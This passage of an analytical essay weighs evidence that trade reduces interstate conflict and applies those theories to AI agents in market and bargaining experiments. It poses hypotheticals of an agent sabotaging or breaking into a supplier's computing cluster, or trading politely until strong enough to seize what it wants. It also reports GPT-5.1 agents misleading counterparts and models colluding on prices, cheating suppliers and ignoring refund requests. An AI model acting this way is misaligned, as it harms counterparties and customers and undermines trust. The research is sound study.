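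Estimates have varied widely with the method. Polachek originally estimated that doubling trade reduced conflict by 15 to 19 percent. This rose to about 35 percent when he first allowed for conflict to affect trade as well. In later work he found that a 10 percent increase in trade led to a 39 percent fall in conflict. At that rate, increasing trade by about a quarter would eliminate conflict, which is hard to believe.

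In *Trade Still Follows the Flag* (2004), Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny jointly estimated how trade and conflict affect each other. In their estimates, conflict clearly reduced trade, but trade no longer had any significant effect on conflict. In 2005, Hyung Min Kim and David Rousseau also found no evidence that trade reduced conflict.

Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010), in *Trade Does Promote Peace*, reanalyzed the data from both studies and argued that each had left out something important. Their argument relies on the gravity model of trade, which Hegre (2009) had also applied to this debate in *Trade Dependence or Size Dependence*. In this model, trade between two countries is proportional to the product of their sizes and falls with the distance between them.

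Distance and size also affect fighting. Neighbors trade more than distant countries do, but they also have more borders to dispute and shorter routes for their armies. A study that ignores distance therefore attributes the effects of proximity to trade, which can hide any peaceful effect. Large countries likewise trade more in total and get into more disputes. When trade is measured as a share of GDP, the bias from size can run the other way, since a large economy usually has a low ratio. Hegre and colleagues found that one study had left distance out of its explanation of disputes, and the other had not adequately controlled for size. After they corrected both problems, trade again reduced conflict, and conflict still reduced trade.

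They also argued that the earlier results made no sense, because leaders who know that fighting will reduce their trade and ignore this are acting irrationally. This argument is less convincing than the statistics. The lost trade may be small compared with what the leaders are fighting over, or, as Adam Smith complained, the people who want the war may not be the ones who pay for it. And in the bargaining model, a rational leader who sees that a rival depends on trade may demand more from that rival.

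Keshk, Reuveny and Pollins replied the same year, in a study that *For better trade, give peace a chance* (2010) summarizes. They tried several ways of modeling distance and still called the evidence that trade brings peace "weak and inconsistent". Their results could support several different theories, depending on how they treated missing trade data and defined conflict. The effect of conflict on trade was strong under every approach they tried. They allowed that trade might promote peace in limited circumstances, particularly between countries already at peace.

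Hegre and colleagues have the better case on distance and size, because both affect trade and war, and leaving them out is a clear mistake. Their critics were right that the result is fragile. Later work has mostly supported the view that trade promotes peace. Marginal Revolution's *Free Trade and Peace* (2019) quotes a study by Jong-Wha Lee and Ju Hyun Pyun, who used 243,225 observations from 1950 to 2000. They too allowed for trade and conflict to affect each other, and found that trade between two countries significantly promoted peace, especially if they shared a border.

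Pooling the studies cannot settle whether trade causes peace or peace causes trade. van Bergeijk and Moons (2010), in *Economic Diplomacy and Economic Security*, combined results from many studies and found a highly significant link between economic and political relations, especially for imports. But they pooled t-values, which divide each estimate by its standard error. A large t-value indicates that chance alone is unlikely to have produced a result, but the effect could still be small, or peace could be causing trade.

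### Cheaper flights and fewer disputes

A more convincing test would examine countries whose trade with each other grew for reasons unrelated to their politics. *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this using improvements in air transport, with data from 1962 to 2014. As cargo planes became cheaper and better, trade grew most between countries connected by a short flight but a long sea voyage.

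CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, which one of the study's researchers co-wrote for the Washington think tank, reports an estimate that doubling trade reduces the probability of a military conflict by about 30 percent. The researchers compared pairs of countries for which better planes shortened trade routes by different amounts. Lithuania and Iraq are about 14,000 kilometers apart by sea but less than 3,000 by air, while Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so better planes made little difference to them. The researchers found a similar result using the opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia.

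This design deals with reverse causation much better than the older studies did, since relations between countries such as Lithuania and Iraq do not affect the shape of the coastline. But planes also carry tourists, students, migrants and diplomats, any of whom might improve relations without trade playing a part. Better planes also make it easier to move soldiers, which would have the opposite effect. The evidence from Soviet airspace is also limited because Western European and East Asian countries seldom confront each other militarily.

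Ito's estimate is much smaller. He compared each pair of countries with itself in other years and controlled for anything that affected one country's relations with all others in a given year. Between democracies, doubling trade was associated with a drop of about 0.05 percentage points in the chance of a dispute, roughly a tenth of the average risk across all pairs. The link was weaker when either state was not a democracy, and he found none when both were authoritarian.

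He also tried to repeat an influential 2008 study by Philippe Martin and colleagues, who had used tariff preferences for poor countries as a source of changes in trade. Their code produced values of 5 and 8 for a variable that should have been only 0, 1 or 2. After Ito corrected the code, the preferences no longer predicted trade as expected, so he dropped the method and used the previous year's trade instead.

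Ito's estimate is the smaller one, which is odd. If conflict reduces trade, a study that does not fully separate that effect from trade's effect on conflict should overestimate how much trade prevents conflict. Errors in the trade data may have pulled his estimate toward zero, or the estimate from air transport may include the effects of passenger travel. The two studies also use different years and definitions of conflict.

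Together, the newest studies make it likely that trade reduces conflict on average, and that doubling it cuts the risk by between a tenth and a third. Even the larger figure would reduce an annual risk of 0.44 percent only to about 0.31 percent. For a pair of rivals with a 10 percent chance of a dispute each year, it would lower that chance to about 7 percent. That is a worthwhile reduction, but the pair could still expect a dispute about every 14 years.

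### The same states with more trade

Like most of the human evidence, these studies support the circumstances version of the claim and provide almost no evidence for the motive version. The best designs deliberately remove differences in motive. Ito compares each pair of states with itself over time, which excludes any lasting difference in what governments want. Feng and colleagues chose air transport because it changed trade without changing anyone's goals.

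Ito explains his finding about democracies by arguing that voters and companies can punish an elected government for a war with an important trading partner, while an authoritarian government has less to fear from them. His explanation again depends on whether those who decide on a war suffer for it, not on whether they want money more.

It would be hard to test the effect of motive by rating how far each government put revenue ahead of religion, territory or prestige. The governments that cared most about revenue would probably also trade the most, so it would be hard to tell whether the motive or the trade kept them out of wars. Historians also judge what a government wanted partly by what it fought over, so the ratings would depend partly on the wars they were meant to explain.

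## Which commercial ties restrain war and which do not

Whether trade restrains two countries from war may depend less on how much they trade than on what they trade, since losing a supply of oil can hurt a country more than losing a supply of shirts. It may also depend on who else they trade with and whether they expect the trade to continue. Studies that measure only the amount of trade miss these differences, which may partly explain why their results are so fragile.

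### Trade with the opponent and trade with everyone else

In *Make Trade Not War?* (2008), Martin, Mayer and Thoenig argued that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, while their trade with the rest of the world makes it more likely.

Their model begins with a dispute that both countries would do better to settle. Because each has private information about how it would fare in a war, some negotiations fail even under the best possible bargaining procedure. For two identical countries, the chance that the dispute ends in war is roughly

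1 − (C/V)^2

where C is the share of its welfare that each country would lose in a war, and V measures how uncertain each is about the other's prospects.

Trade matters because it changes C. Every country in the model makes different goods, and consumers want variety. Suppose a war between two countries would destroy 10 percent of each one's workforce and raise the cost of trade between them by 30 percent, but not affect their other trade. If consumers can replace one country's goods with another's only moderately well, C is about 0.15 + 0.3b − 0.05m, where b is what a country imports from its opponent and m is what it imports from everyone else, both as shares of its income. The last term is negative because a country that buys a lot from neutral countries spends less on the goods that a war would make scarce.

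With V at 0.2, these invented numbers give the following results:

| Imports from the opponent (b) | Imports from everyone else (m) | Welfare lost in a war (C) | Chance that a dispute ends in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 14.1% | 50% |
| 4% | 30% | 14.7% | 46% |
| 2% | 60% | 12.6% | 60% |
| 4% | 60% | 13.2% | 56% |

Globalization increases both kinds of trade, as in the last row. The two countries trade twice as much with each other as in the first row, yet they are more likely to fight. In the model this happens whenever there are enough other countries to trade with. (Outside trade would matter less than in the table if goods from different countries were closer substitutes, as most estimates suggest.)

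World wars are an exception to the theory. If every country belonged to one of two hostile blocs, no neutral countries would be left to trade with, so globalization should make such a war less likely. The theory could also fail for parts that are useful only together. A car factory that loses its supply of engines has no use for gearboxes from a neutral country, so buying gearboxes there does not reduce the economic damage of fighting the country that makes the engines.

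To test the theory, Martin and colleagues first checked that conflict mainly disrupts trade between the opponents. In their preferred estimate, this trade falls by more than a third during a dispute and takes about 17 years to return to normal. Imports from other countries fall by only about 5 percent.

They then analyzed 223,788 yearly observations of pairs of states between 1950 and 2000, including 1,223 with at least a display of force. They used trade figures from four years earlier to limit reverse causation. Since most disputes concern borders, minorities or local resources, they expected trade to matter mainly between neighbors, and found that it did.

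For countries less than 1,000 kilometers apart, the estimated risk of a dispute in 2000 was 4.46 percent a year. If trade between these neighbors had stayed at its 1970 level, the risk would have been higher, at 4.81 percent. If their trade with everyone else had stayed at its 1970 level, the risk would have been lower, at 3.41 percent. With both at 1970 levels, it would have been 3.67 percent, so by this estimate 30 years of globalization raised the risk by about a fifth. For countries more than 2,000 kilometers apart, trade made almost no difference to the risk.

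The finding about trade with other countries is more secure than the one about trade between two states. When Martin and colleagues compared each pair of states with itself over time, trade with other countries still went with more disputes, but trade between the two no longer had a clear effect. They attributed this to poor trade data for countries in conflict and turned to two outside influences on trade: European tariff preferences for poor countries, and remoteness, which measures how far a pair is from other large economies. With these, both effects appeared as predicted. However, once Ito had corrected the code, the tariff preferences no longer predicted trade as expected.

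The effect of outside trade is better supported. Reverse causation probably doesn't explain it, because conflict slightly reduces a country's trade with others, which would hide the effect instead of creating it. But ambition might, since a rising power may both trade more and start more quarrels.

Trade with third countries can also restrain a country if those partners are willing to use their leverage. Kinne (2014), in *Does third-party trade reduce conflict?*, considered third countries that depend on trade with both a potential attacker and its target. Their trade with the target gives them a reason to want peace. Their trade with the attacker makes a threat of sanctions believable, because a country that would be hurt by its own sanctions is unlikely to threaten them unless it is serious. Kinne found that states were substantially less likely to start a conflict when more third countries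 were in this position. Third-party trade that merely gave the attacker more to lose did not change the attacker's behavior.

### Open capital markets and land not worth taking

In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), Erik Gartzke argued that economic development and open capital markets do more to restrain war than trade in goods does.

Economic development makes conquest less profitable. An invader can seize a mine and keep digging, but the employees of a software company can leave or refuse to work. Gartzke therefore expected rich neighbors to stop fighting over land. He also expected development to help countries send forces farther from home, so they could still fight over how distant governments behave.

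Open capital markets give governments a way to show how determined they are. When a government threatens war, investors sell its bonds and move their money abroad. A government that keeps up the threat while its currency falls accepts an economic loss that a bluffer would avoid, so its opponent learns how determined it is without a fight.

Gartzke studied pairs of states from 1950 to 1992 and found that those with more open capital markets had fewer disputes, as did more developed neighbors. Once he included these factors and a measure of shared interests, democracy no longer made a significant difference. This challenged the well-known finding that democracies rarely fight each other.

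Dafoe (2011), in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, attributed Gartzke's result about democracy to three problems in his analysis: it left out certain communist countries and years before 1966, included controls for region, and handled the passage of time incorrectly. By then, Gartzke had found further support in records of international crises, which reflect leaders' decisions better than records of minor clashes do. Dafoe and Russett's 2013 paper, subtitled "The Evidence Still Says No", also rejected his result.

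Later work favors Dafoe. Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, calculated that a hidden factor could account for the whole link between democracy and peace only if it were 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs. When they tested Gartzke's variables, financial openness met the minimum conditions only for disputes in the 1980s, and only with one measure of democracy.

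Open markets could still reduce conflict even if they do not explain why democracies get along. In *Observing the capitalist peace*, Dafoe and Kelsey (2014) tested whether they work in the way Gartzke described. They chose six cases in which market signals should have been easiest to see, then searched news reports and government documents for evidence that people had judged a government's determination by its market losses. They concluded that such signals may matter in major conflicts but probably explain little of the link between open capital markets and peace, which still lacks a well-supported explanation.

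### Expecting to be cut off

Dale Copeland argued in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that leaders care less about current trade than about the trade they expect in the future. A dependent state keeps the peace while it expects trade to continue, but the same dependence gives it a reason to attack if it expects to lose access to markets or raw materials.

Suppose a country gains 10 from importing oil. It has built its industry around that oil, so it would lose 40 if the supplier cut it off. A war to seize the oil fields would leave it 20 worse off on average. If it thinks trade will continue with probability *q*, peace is worth 10*q* − 40(1 − *q*), which is better than the −20 from war when *q* is above 0.4. With a 90 percent chance of continued trade, peace is worth 5 and the country stays at peace. With a 30 percent chance, peace is worth −25 and the country attacks. A country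 that had never imported the oil would have no such reason to attack, because it would lose nothing by going without it.

The supplier could prevent the war by guaranteeing future sales, but the buyer may not believe the promise will last. This is the kind of commitment problem Powell described, with access to oil in place of military strength.

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor is the classic example. The United States supplied about 80 percent of Japan's oil until it stopped sales in the summer of 1941. Japan's leaders knew their reserves would run out within about two years, and in December they went to war, partly to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies. But the United States imposed the embargo in response to Japan's war in China and its occupation of French Indochina. Expectations about trade explain Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 much better than they explain its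 conquest of its neighbors since 1931.

Applying Copeland's theory also requires knowing what leaders expected. Historians can look for evidence of this in archives, but leaders who had already decided on war had a motive to claim that their enemies were cutting off their trade.

### Trade that holds alliances together

In *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, Jackson and Nei (2015) asked when a network of alliances can remain peaceful. In their model, a group of allies attacks a country if together they can defeat it and its allies and profit from doing so. A network is stable if no group wants to attack and no country wants to change its alliances.

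They showed that without trade, no alliance network is both peaceful and stable. Maintaining alliances takes resources, so a country that is already safe will drop one it does not need, which can leave some country vulnerable to attack. Trade gives countries another reason to keep their alliances, so it supports a denser network in which each country has more allies to defend it and less reason to turn on a partner.

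Jackson and Nei pointed out that wars between states became much rarer after 1950, as trade and alliances grew denser and more stable. They also found that countries that traded heavily with their allies were less likely to go to war with anyone. But the timing is weak evidence, because nuclear weapons spread in the same decades and gave the major powers a much stronger reason to avoid war.

### Europe in 1914

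In 1914 Germany went to war with two of its major trading partners. The year before, Britain had been the largest buyer of German exports, and nearly half of Russia's imports had come from Germany.

The conflict between Austria-Hungary and Serbia that started the First World War fits the theory in *Make Trade Not War?* quite well. Serbia had once sold most of its exports to Austria-Hungary. In 1906 Austria-Hungary closed its border to Serbian livestock to pressure the Serbian government. Serbia found other buyers, including Germany, and became much less dependent on its neighbor. By 1914 each had less to lose economically from a war with the other.

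The rest of the war fits the theory badly, since global trade was supposed to make a war between two great coalitions less likely. Its defenders could reply that few leaders in July 1914 thought they were choosing a world war. That may be true, but losses that leaders do not foresee cannot restrain them.

Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu offered a better defense of trade in *Trading on Preconceptions* (2012). They argued that the war began among the less economically integrated countries of eastern Europe and that alliances then drew in the more integrated powers, which had settled several earlier crises among themselves. This also qualifies Jackson and Nei's theory, because the alliances of 1914 spread a local war that they might have been expected to deter. Governments had little time to learn from signals in the capital markets, because London bond prices hardly moved until late July.

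Copeland thinks German leaders feared that rival empires would shut them out of markets and raw materials, and that this fear strengthened the case for fighting Russia before it grew too strong. There is evidence of such fears, but German trade was still growing quickly. Russia's growing army gave German leaders a reason to attack early, whatever they expected to happen to trade. The war led to a British naval blockade, which did far more damage to German trade than any tariff had.

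### Russian gas before 2022

In 2021 Russia supplied about 45 percent of the European Union's gas imports and sent about three-quarters of its own gas exports to Europe. German governments had defended this trade for decades as a way to give both sides a stake in peace, but Russia still invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

Most of the trade that was supposed to keep Russia from going to war was with countries it did not invade. Russia bought about a quarter of Ukraine's exports in 2013 but only about 5 percent in 2021. It also needed Ukraine's pipelines to reach its European customers, until new pipelines under the Baltic and Black Seas provided other routes. Russian gas shipments through Ukraine fell from about 104 billion cubic meters in 2011 to about 42 billion in 2021. As Martin and colleagues would predict, trade with other countries reduced what Russia stood to lose by fighting Ukraine.

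Kinne expected countries that trade with both sides to restrain an attacker, since they can threaten sanctions. European buyers were in this position, and they threatened severe sanctions before Russia invaded Ukraine. But their dependence on Russian gas probably made the threat less convincing. Kinne argued that a threat is more believable when it would be expensive to carry out, but if it is too expensive, the attacker may expect its customers to back down.

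Copeland's account fits Russia's behavior in 2014 better than in 2022. In 2013 and 2014 Ukraine was choosing between a trade agreement with the European Union and closer ties with Russia, so Russian leaders could reasonably expect to lose a major partner. By 2022 they had already lost most of that trade. Europe planned to use less gas in the long run, but it was still buying a lot from Russia, and invading Ukraine was more likely to reduce those sales than to protect them.

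Motive may matter more here than in most cases political scientists study. In a 2021 essay, Vladimir Putin argued that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. A government that cared only about gas revenue would have had little reason to invade Ukraine. This gives some support to the motive version of the claim, though a leader's stated ideals can also be an excuse. Ukraine kept letting Russian gas through its pipelines, and collecting the fees, until the start of 2025, so trade between two countries can evidently survive almost three years of full-scale war when both still profit from it.

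### Trade as a weapon

Russia used the gas trade against Europe. It cut deliveries in stages in 2022, and by September it had stopped sending gas through its main pipeline to Germany. Prices soared, but European countries found other suppliers faster than many people expected. By 2023 Russia supplied only about 15 percent of the EU's gas imports.

Hirschman described this kind of power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), long before he wrote about gentle commerce. He argued that a country gains influence over its partners when it can interrupt trade that they need more than it does. Nazi Germany had gained this influence in southeastern Europe by becoming the main buyer of the region's crops.

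Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman applied the idea to networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Many global networks have a few central points that nearly everyone has to use, and a state with authority over one of these points can exclude its enemies. In 2012, for example, SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions.

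In a more recent model, *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024), Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger found that a country's power to coerce rises disproportionately as it approaches control of an entire industry. A rough calculation helps explain why. If a supplier with 80 percent of a market stops selling, the others have to produce five times as much as before to replace it. If it has 95 percent, they have to produce 20 times as much. Buyers can therefore become much safer by moving a small share of their purchases to other suppliers. But if every country tries to protect itself separately, the world loses more trade than it needs to.

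China, which refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, has this kind of power. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, it began requiring export licenses for several of these metals and the magnets made from them. Within weeks, some foreign carmakers had to pause production. Neither country used force, so a study that counted only militarized disputes would have missed the conflict.

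### What each account predicts for AI agents

Suppose agent A rents processor hours from agent B, which controls a computing cluster. Martin and colleagues' account implies that A becomes more willing to sabotage B as other sellers enter the market, because A could easily replace B's processor hours. A researcher could test this by adding other sellers while holding A's purchases from B constant.

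On Copeland's account, A would be most likely to break into the cluster if it learned, before its contract ended, that B would probably not renew it, even if B had always treated A well. This risk should depend on the agent's goal. A profit-seeker would lose all the future income the cluster would have brought it, but an agent that needs the cluster only to finish a calculation in March would not mind losing access in April.

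Research on trade as a weapon suggests that if B is the only seller, it will demand higher prices or other concessions, and A will usually give in. The relationship would look peaceful if we counted only attacks. But A would have a strong reason to find another supplier, and if it could not, the danger Copeland describes would return whenever B threatened to stop selling.

Gartzke's argument about development may not carry over to AI agents, because a thief can copy software. An agent could still show it was serious by putting up money it would lose if it backed down.

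If these predictions hold, anyone designing a market for agents faces a tradeoff, because having more sellers protects A from extortion but gives it less to lose by attacking any one of them. Kinne's finding suggests a partial solution. If A and B both sold to the same large customer, and that customer needed both of them, it would have a reason to threaten to stop buying from whichever one attacked the other. The customer would need to know who had attacked, which is harder to establish when a server crashes than when an army invades.

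## How well AI agents trade when trade is the only option

In the simplest market experiments with AI agents, the agents can bargain or walk away, but they cannot steal or sabotage. These experiments test whether agents can find deals that benefit both sides and agree on the terms. The claim that commercially motivated agents favor exchange over conflict depends on this ability, because a profit motive gives two agents little reason to keep the peace if they lack the skill to reach a deal.

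### Snowboards and books

For Anthropic's office marketplace, Claude first interviewed each of the 69 employees for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what price. The answers shaped the instructions for that person's agent. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents took turns in random order in a Slack channel and listed more than 500 items. They had no set procedure for negotiating, so they had to find partners and haggle in ordinary English.

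Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people and goods. The 186 deals come from the one copy whose trades the employees carried out in person. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in that copy and one other. In the remaining two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

The real market worked by most measures. Participants rated the deals as fair, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service. But a completed deal is a weak measure of success, because an agent can buy something at a good price that its owner doesn't need. One employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

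The sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), measured this problem directly. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they like to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled over the books. The aim was for everyone to go home with one they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could compare each agent's ranking with its owner's.

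The two rankings agreed on 61 percent of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical agent got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 by chance. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and it may be, but an agent that knows so little will often pursue the wrong book, even if it bargains well. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their owners, and less because of how they traded.

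An agent working for a company's profit has an easier job here because it can judge any offer in money and does not have to guess its owner's tastes, such as whether they prefer crime novels to biographies.

### Better models and unnoticed losses

In the two office markets that mixed the models, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average than people represented by Haiku. Forty-four items sold in both markets, once through Opus and once through Haiku, and Opus got $3.64 more per item on average. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid up the price, while Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35 after a buyer bargained. Opus also sold a broken folding bike for $65 that Haiku sold to the same buyer for $38.

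The ruby example suggests why a better model might help more than a tougher prompt. An agent told to bargain hard still has to judge what a ruby is worth and when to wait for a second bidder. But Anthropic's evidence on instructions was weaker than its evidence on models, because it assigned the models at random but let participants choose their own bargaining style. Participants who wanted an aggressive seller may have differed from their colleagues in other ways besides their asking prices.

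*Project Swap* was better designed to compare the effects of models and instructions. Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times, varying both, and again found that the model made more difference to how well an agent negotiated. This may not hold in every market. Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra in which the way people prompted their agents did affect the results.

The employees with weaker agents did not seem to notice that they had done worse. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both parties, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. The employees also ranked the four markets by what their agents had bought and sold in each, before learning which market was real. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results. If nobody could tell the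 difference, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time.

With only 28 people, the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference for Opus. Still, the losses evidently weren't obvious, even to people who saw all four results. This weakens one of the arguments for commercial agents, that they have to behave well to keep their customers, because customers who can't tell a bad deal from a good one have no reason to leave.

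### People, language models and a calculating program

The office markets had no human bargainers to compare the agents with. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested people, language models and a purpose-built program on the same bargaining game.

Three players start with ten chips of each color. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. Every other color has a different value for each player, anywhere from 10 cents to $1, and players know only their own values. On each turn, one player offers chips of one color for chips of another. The other two accept or refuse at the same time, and if both accept, one of them, chosen at random, gets the trade. The game ends after nine proposals, three from each player.

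The 216 human participants played 144 games in groups of three, using two, three or four colors, and earned real money from their trades. Qian and colleagues then replayed the same starting positions with groups of language models (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2024) and with groups of Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent is a program that keeps a list of the values the other players might place on their chips. It makes the proposal with the highest expected profit, and each time someone accepts or refuses a trade, it removes the values that are inconsistent with that response.

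Success was the group's total gain as a percentage of the largest gain possible without leaving any player worse off. The Bayesian agents reached 74 to 80 percent, depending on the number of colors. In the three-color game, language models reached 62 percent and people reached 59 percent. GPT-4o did about as well as people, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

Language models and people reached that result in different ways. The language models made cautious proposals that gave much of the gain to the other player, and other language models usually accepted them. People proposed trades that looked fair, but other people rejected them more often. The Bayesian agents gained the most, even though they asked for a lot and were often refused.

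A calculation shows why refusals can be part of a good strategy. Suppose a blue chip is worth 90 cents to the player whose turn it is, and she wants two of them. If she offers three green chips, she gains 30 cents from a trade, and there is a 92 percent chance that at least one of the others will accept. If she offers two, she gains 80 cents, and the chance falls to 69 percent. On average the generous offer earns her 28 cents and the harder one 55. (Offering a single green chip is too greedy. It would gain her $1.30, but only 31 percent of the time, for an average of 40 cents.)

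In Fearon's model, a player who asks for too much risks a fight, but in this game she risks only one of her three turns. The game therefore rewards bold demands more than it would if players could fight, and the Bayesian agents' high score doesn't show how well such agents would do in that case.

The language models' generosity is odd, because their task was to increase the value of their own chips. Each group contained only one kind of player, so the conceding models never traded with a Bayesian agent, which would presumably have taken most of the gains.

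These models are also old. Qian and colleagues found that two later ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, could not reliably propose valid trades. The models of late 2026 trade far more competently. They still fail, but for different reasons.

### When agents know each other's values

Political scientists often blame failed bargains on private information, as when one side bluffs about its strength. If that were the only cause, two agents that each knew exactly what a deal was worth to the other should rarely fail to agree. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Should Know What?* with ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. They told every agent to maximize its own gains and, in most experiments, had each model trade with copies of itself.

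One of their markets was an auction with three buyers and three sellers, each wanting to trade a single item. Each buyer submitted one bid and each seller one asking price, all at the same time. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A matched pair traded at the midpoint of their prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

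In one version, the agents knew only their own value or cost and how the buyers and the sellers ranked. In another, they also knew everyone's exact figures. The additional information made the results worse, and for some models much worse:

| Model | Share of possible gains when agents knew rankings | Share when agents knew exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
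| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The agents missed trades that would have benefited both sides because sellers asked too much and buyers bid too little. Suppose an item cost the seller $40 and is worth $100 to the buyer. Any price in between would benefit both. But a seller who knows the buyer could pay $100 may ask for $85, and a buyer who knows the seller's cost may bid $55. The bid is below the asking price, so they don't trade, and they miss out on a combined gain of $60. With less information, neither knows how far it can push, and both have reason to make offers closer to what the item cost them or is worth to them.

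The results fit this explanation. The auction still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, and if all the profitable pairs had traded, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 would each have realized more than 99 percent of the possible gains. But with exact values, sellers asked for prices further above their costs in all ten models, and buyers bid further below their values in nine, which is the clash of demands that Clifton warned about.

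Exact values did most of their harm where the potential gains from trade were largest. When even the least valuable worthwhile trade had a wide margin, nine of the ten models completed fewer trades with exact values than with rankings. These agents each claimed most of the bargaining range, which used up the room for error that a wide range should have left.

The problem also appears when different models face each other. Erdogan and colleagues paired four of the models with one another, and all six combinations did worse in the auction with exact values, by 5 to 15 percentage points.

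### Talking helps agents agree but not always share

Agents that could talk handled the same information better. In a second experiment, one buyer and one seller exchanged up to two, four or six messages about the price of a single item. Some pairs knew only whether a profitable price existed, and others knew both exact figures. With exact figures, the agreement rate rose from 80 to 100 percent for Grok 4.7's agents with up to six messages, and from 70 to 93 percent for GPT-5.1's with up to four.

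The agreements were often very lopsided. Erdogan and colleagues scored each deal from 0 (one side gets everything) to 1 (an even split), so a 95–5 split scores 0.19. With exact figures, the average score of Grok 4.7's agreements fell from 0.89 to 0.17. Its sellers took 98.7 percent of the gain when they made the first offer and 17.4 percent when the buyer did.

A two-message conversation allows one offer and one reply, so the agent that replies can only accept or reject the offer. When GPT-5.1's sellers accepted deals from this position, they got 0.4 percent of the gain. In similar experiments, people often reject insultingly low offers, even though it costs them money. An agent that wants only money should accept them, since a little is better than nothing. Such an agent is cheap to buy off, as the claim about profit-seekers predicts, but also easy to exploit.

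Longer conversations usually made the split more even. For Claude Opus 5.5 with exact figures, the average score of its agreements rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six. Longer conversations helped Grok 4.7 much less, so being able to talk does not lead every capable model to a fair division.

In the third experiment, two agents swapped several units of different goods, so a bad deal could shrink the total gain as well as divide it unevenly. Suppose each agent has two units of a good, which it values at $1 each, and values the other's units at $3 each. If they swap everything, each gains $4. If the first agent insists on giving one unit for two, it gains $5, which is $1 more, and the other gains $1, which is $3 less. The first agent can safely insist on this only if it knows that the other would still gain, which it can tell from the other's exact values but not from a ranking.

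GPT-6 Sol made more demands of this kind when it had exact values instead of only rankings, and its agents' total gain fell from 97.7 to 90.8 percent of the maximum. In markets that gave the second agent more room for such demands, that agent's gain rose by 11 percentage points and its partner's fell by more than 22. Exact values helped Claude Sonnet 5, which had missed many good trades with only rankings. Its agents' total gain rose from 72.1 to 85.6 percent of the maximum.

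When agents had ten goods to trade instead of two, exact values improved the results of nine of the ten models and left GPT-6 Sol's almost unchanged. More information seems to help when good trades are hard to find, and to hurt when they are easy to find and the agents only have to agree on how to divide the gains. A market designer can get some of the benefits of both sharing and withholding the exact values by giving them to a neutral mediator. Erdogan and colleagues had a mediator look for the largest total gain that both agents would accept, and the results were close to the maximum.

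Agents could also mislead each other in these conversations. One GPT-5.1 agent called its counteroffer "more balanced", although it would have raised that agent's share from 27 to 93 percent. The other agent objected, and they agreed on a more even deal. In another negotiation, a GPT-5.1 agent claimed that no beneficial trade existed, but a Gemini agent challenged this and secured the best trade available. These are only two cases, but they show that an agent can sometimes protect itself from bad arguments without an outside authority.

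The agent that does best in a negotiation may not be the one that makes the market work best, as GPT-6 Sol's second agents show. A Yale analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models focuses on which model comes out ahead and why. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), the university's December announcement named neither the models nor the winner. Even if the analysis found a clear winner, we would learn little about peace between agents unless it also counted the deals lost to that model's tough bargaining.

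### A market with nothing to steal

The worst an agent could do to another in any of these experiments was refuse, mislead or outbargain it. The agents traded skillfully and were willing to make deals, but since they could not use force, the results are not evidence that they prefer trade to it.

The experiments do not isolate the effect of a commercial motive either. Erdogan and colleagues told all their agents to maximize their own gains, so there was no comparison group of agents with a cause or a fixed task. Both their study and Qian and colleagues' scored only the traders' gains and included no outsiders whom a deal could harm. Cartels and deceived suppliers appear only in experiments with customers and competitors.

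Adding force would change the bargaining itself, as well as give agents an alternative to it. When two of these agents failed to agree, they kept what they had started with, so an agent that demanded too much lost at most the gain from the trade. If either could attack, they might also lose their goods after a failed negotiation. Claude Opus 5.5's agents lost about a third of the possible gains in the auction because their demands clashed, and the same habit would be much more dangerous if the agents could fight.

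A weaker agent might also trade politely only until it became strong enough to take what it wanted, as the English East India Company did in Bengal.

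## What AI agents do when told to out-earn their rivals

An agent that runs a business for months can make money in ways that the agents in those bargaining experiments could not. It can agree with its rivals to raise prices, cheat its suppliers, or ignore customers who want their money back. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, has seen language models do all three while running simulated vending machines.

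### The rules of the vending contest

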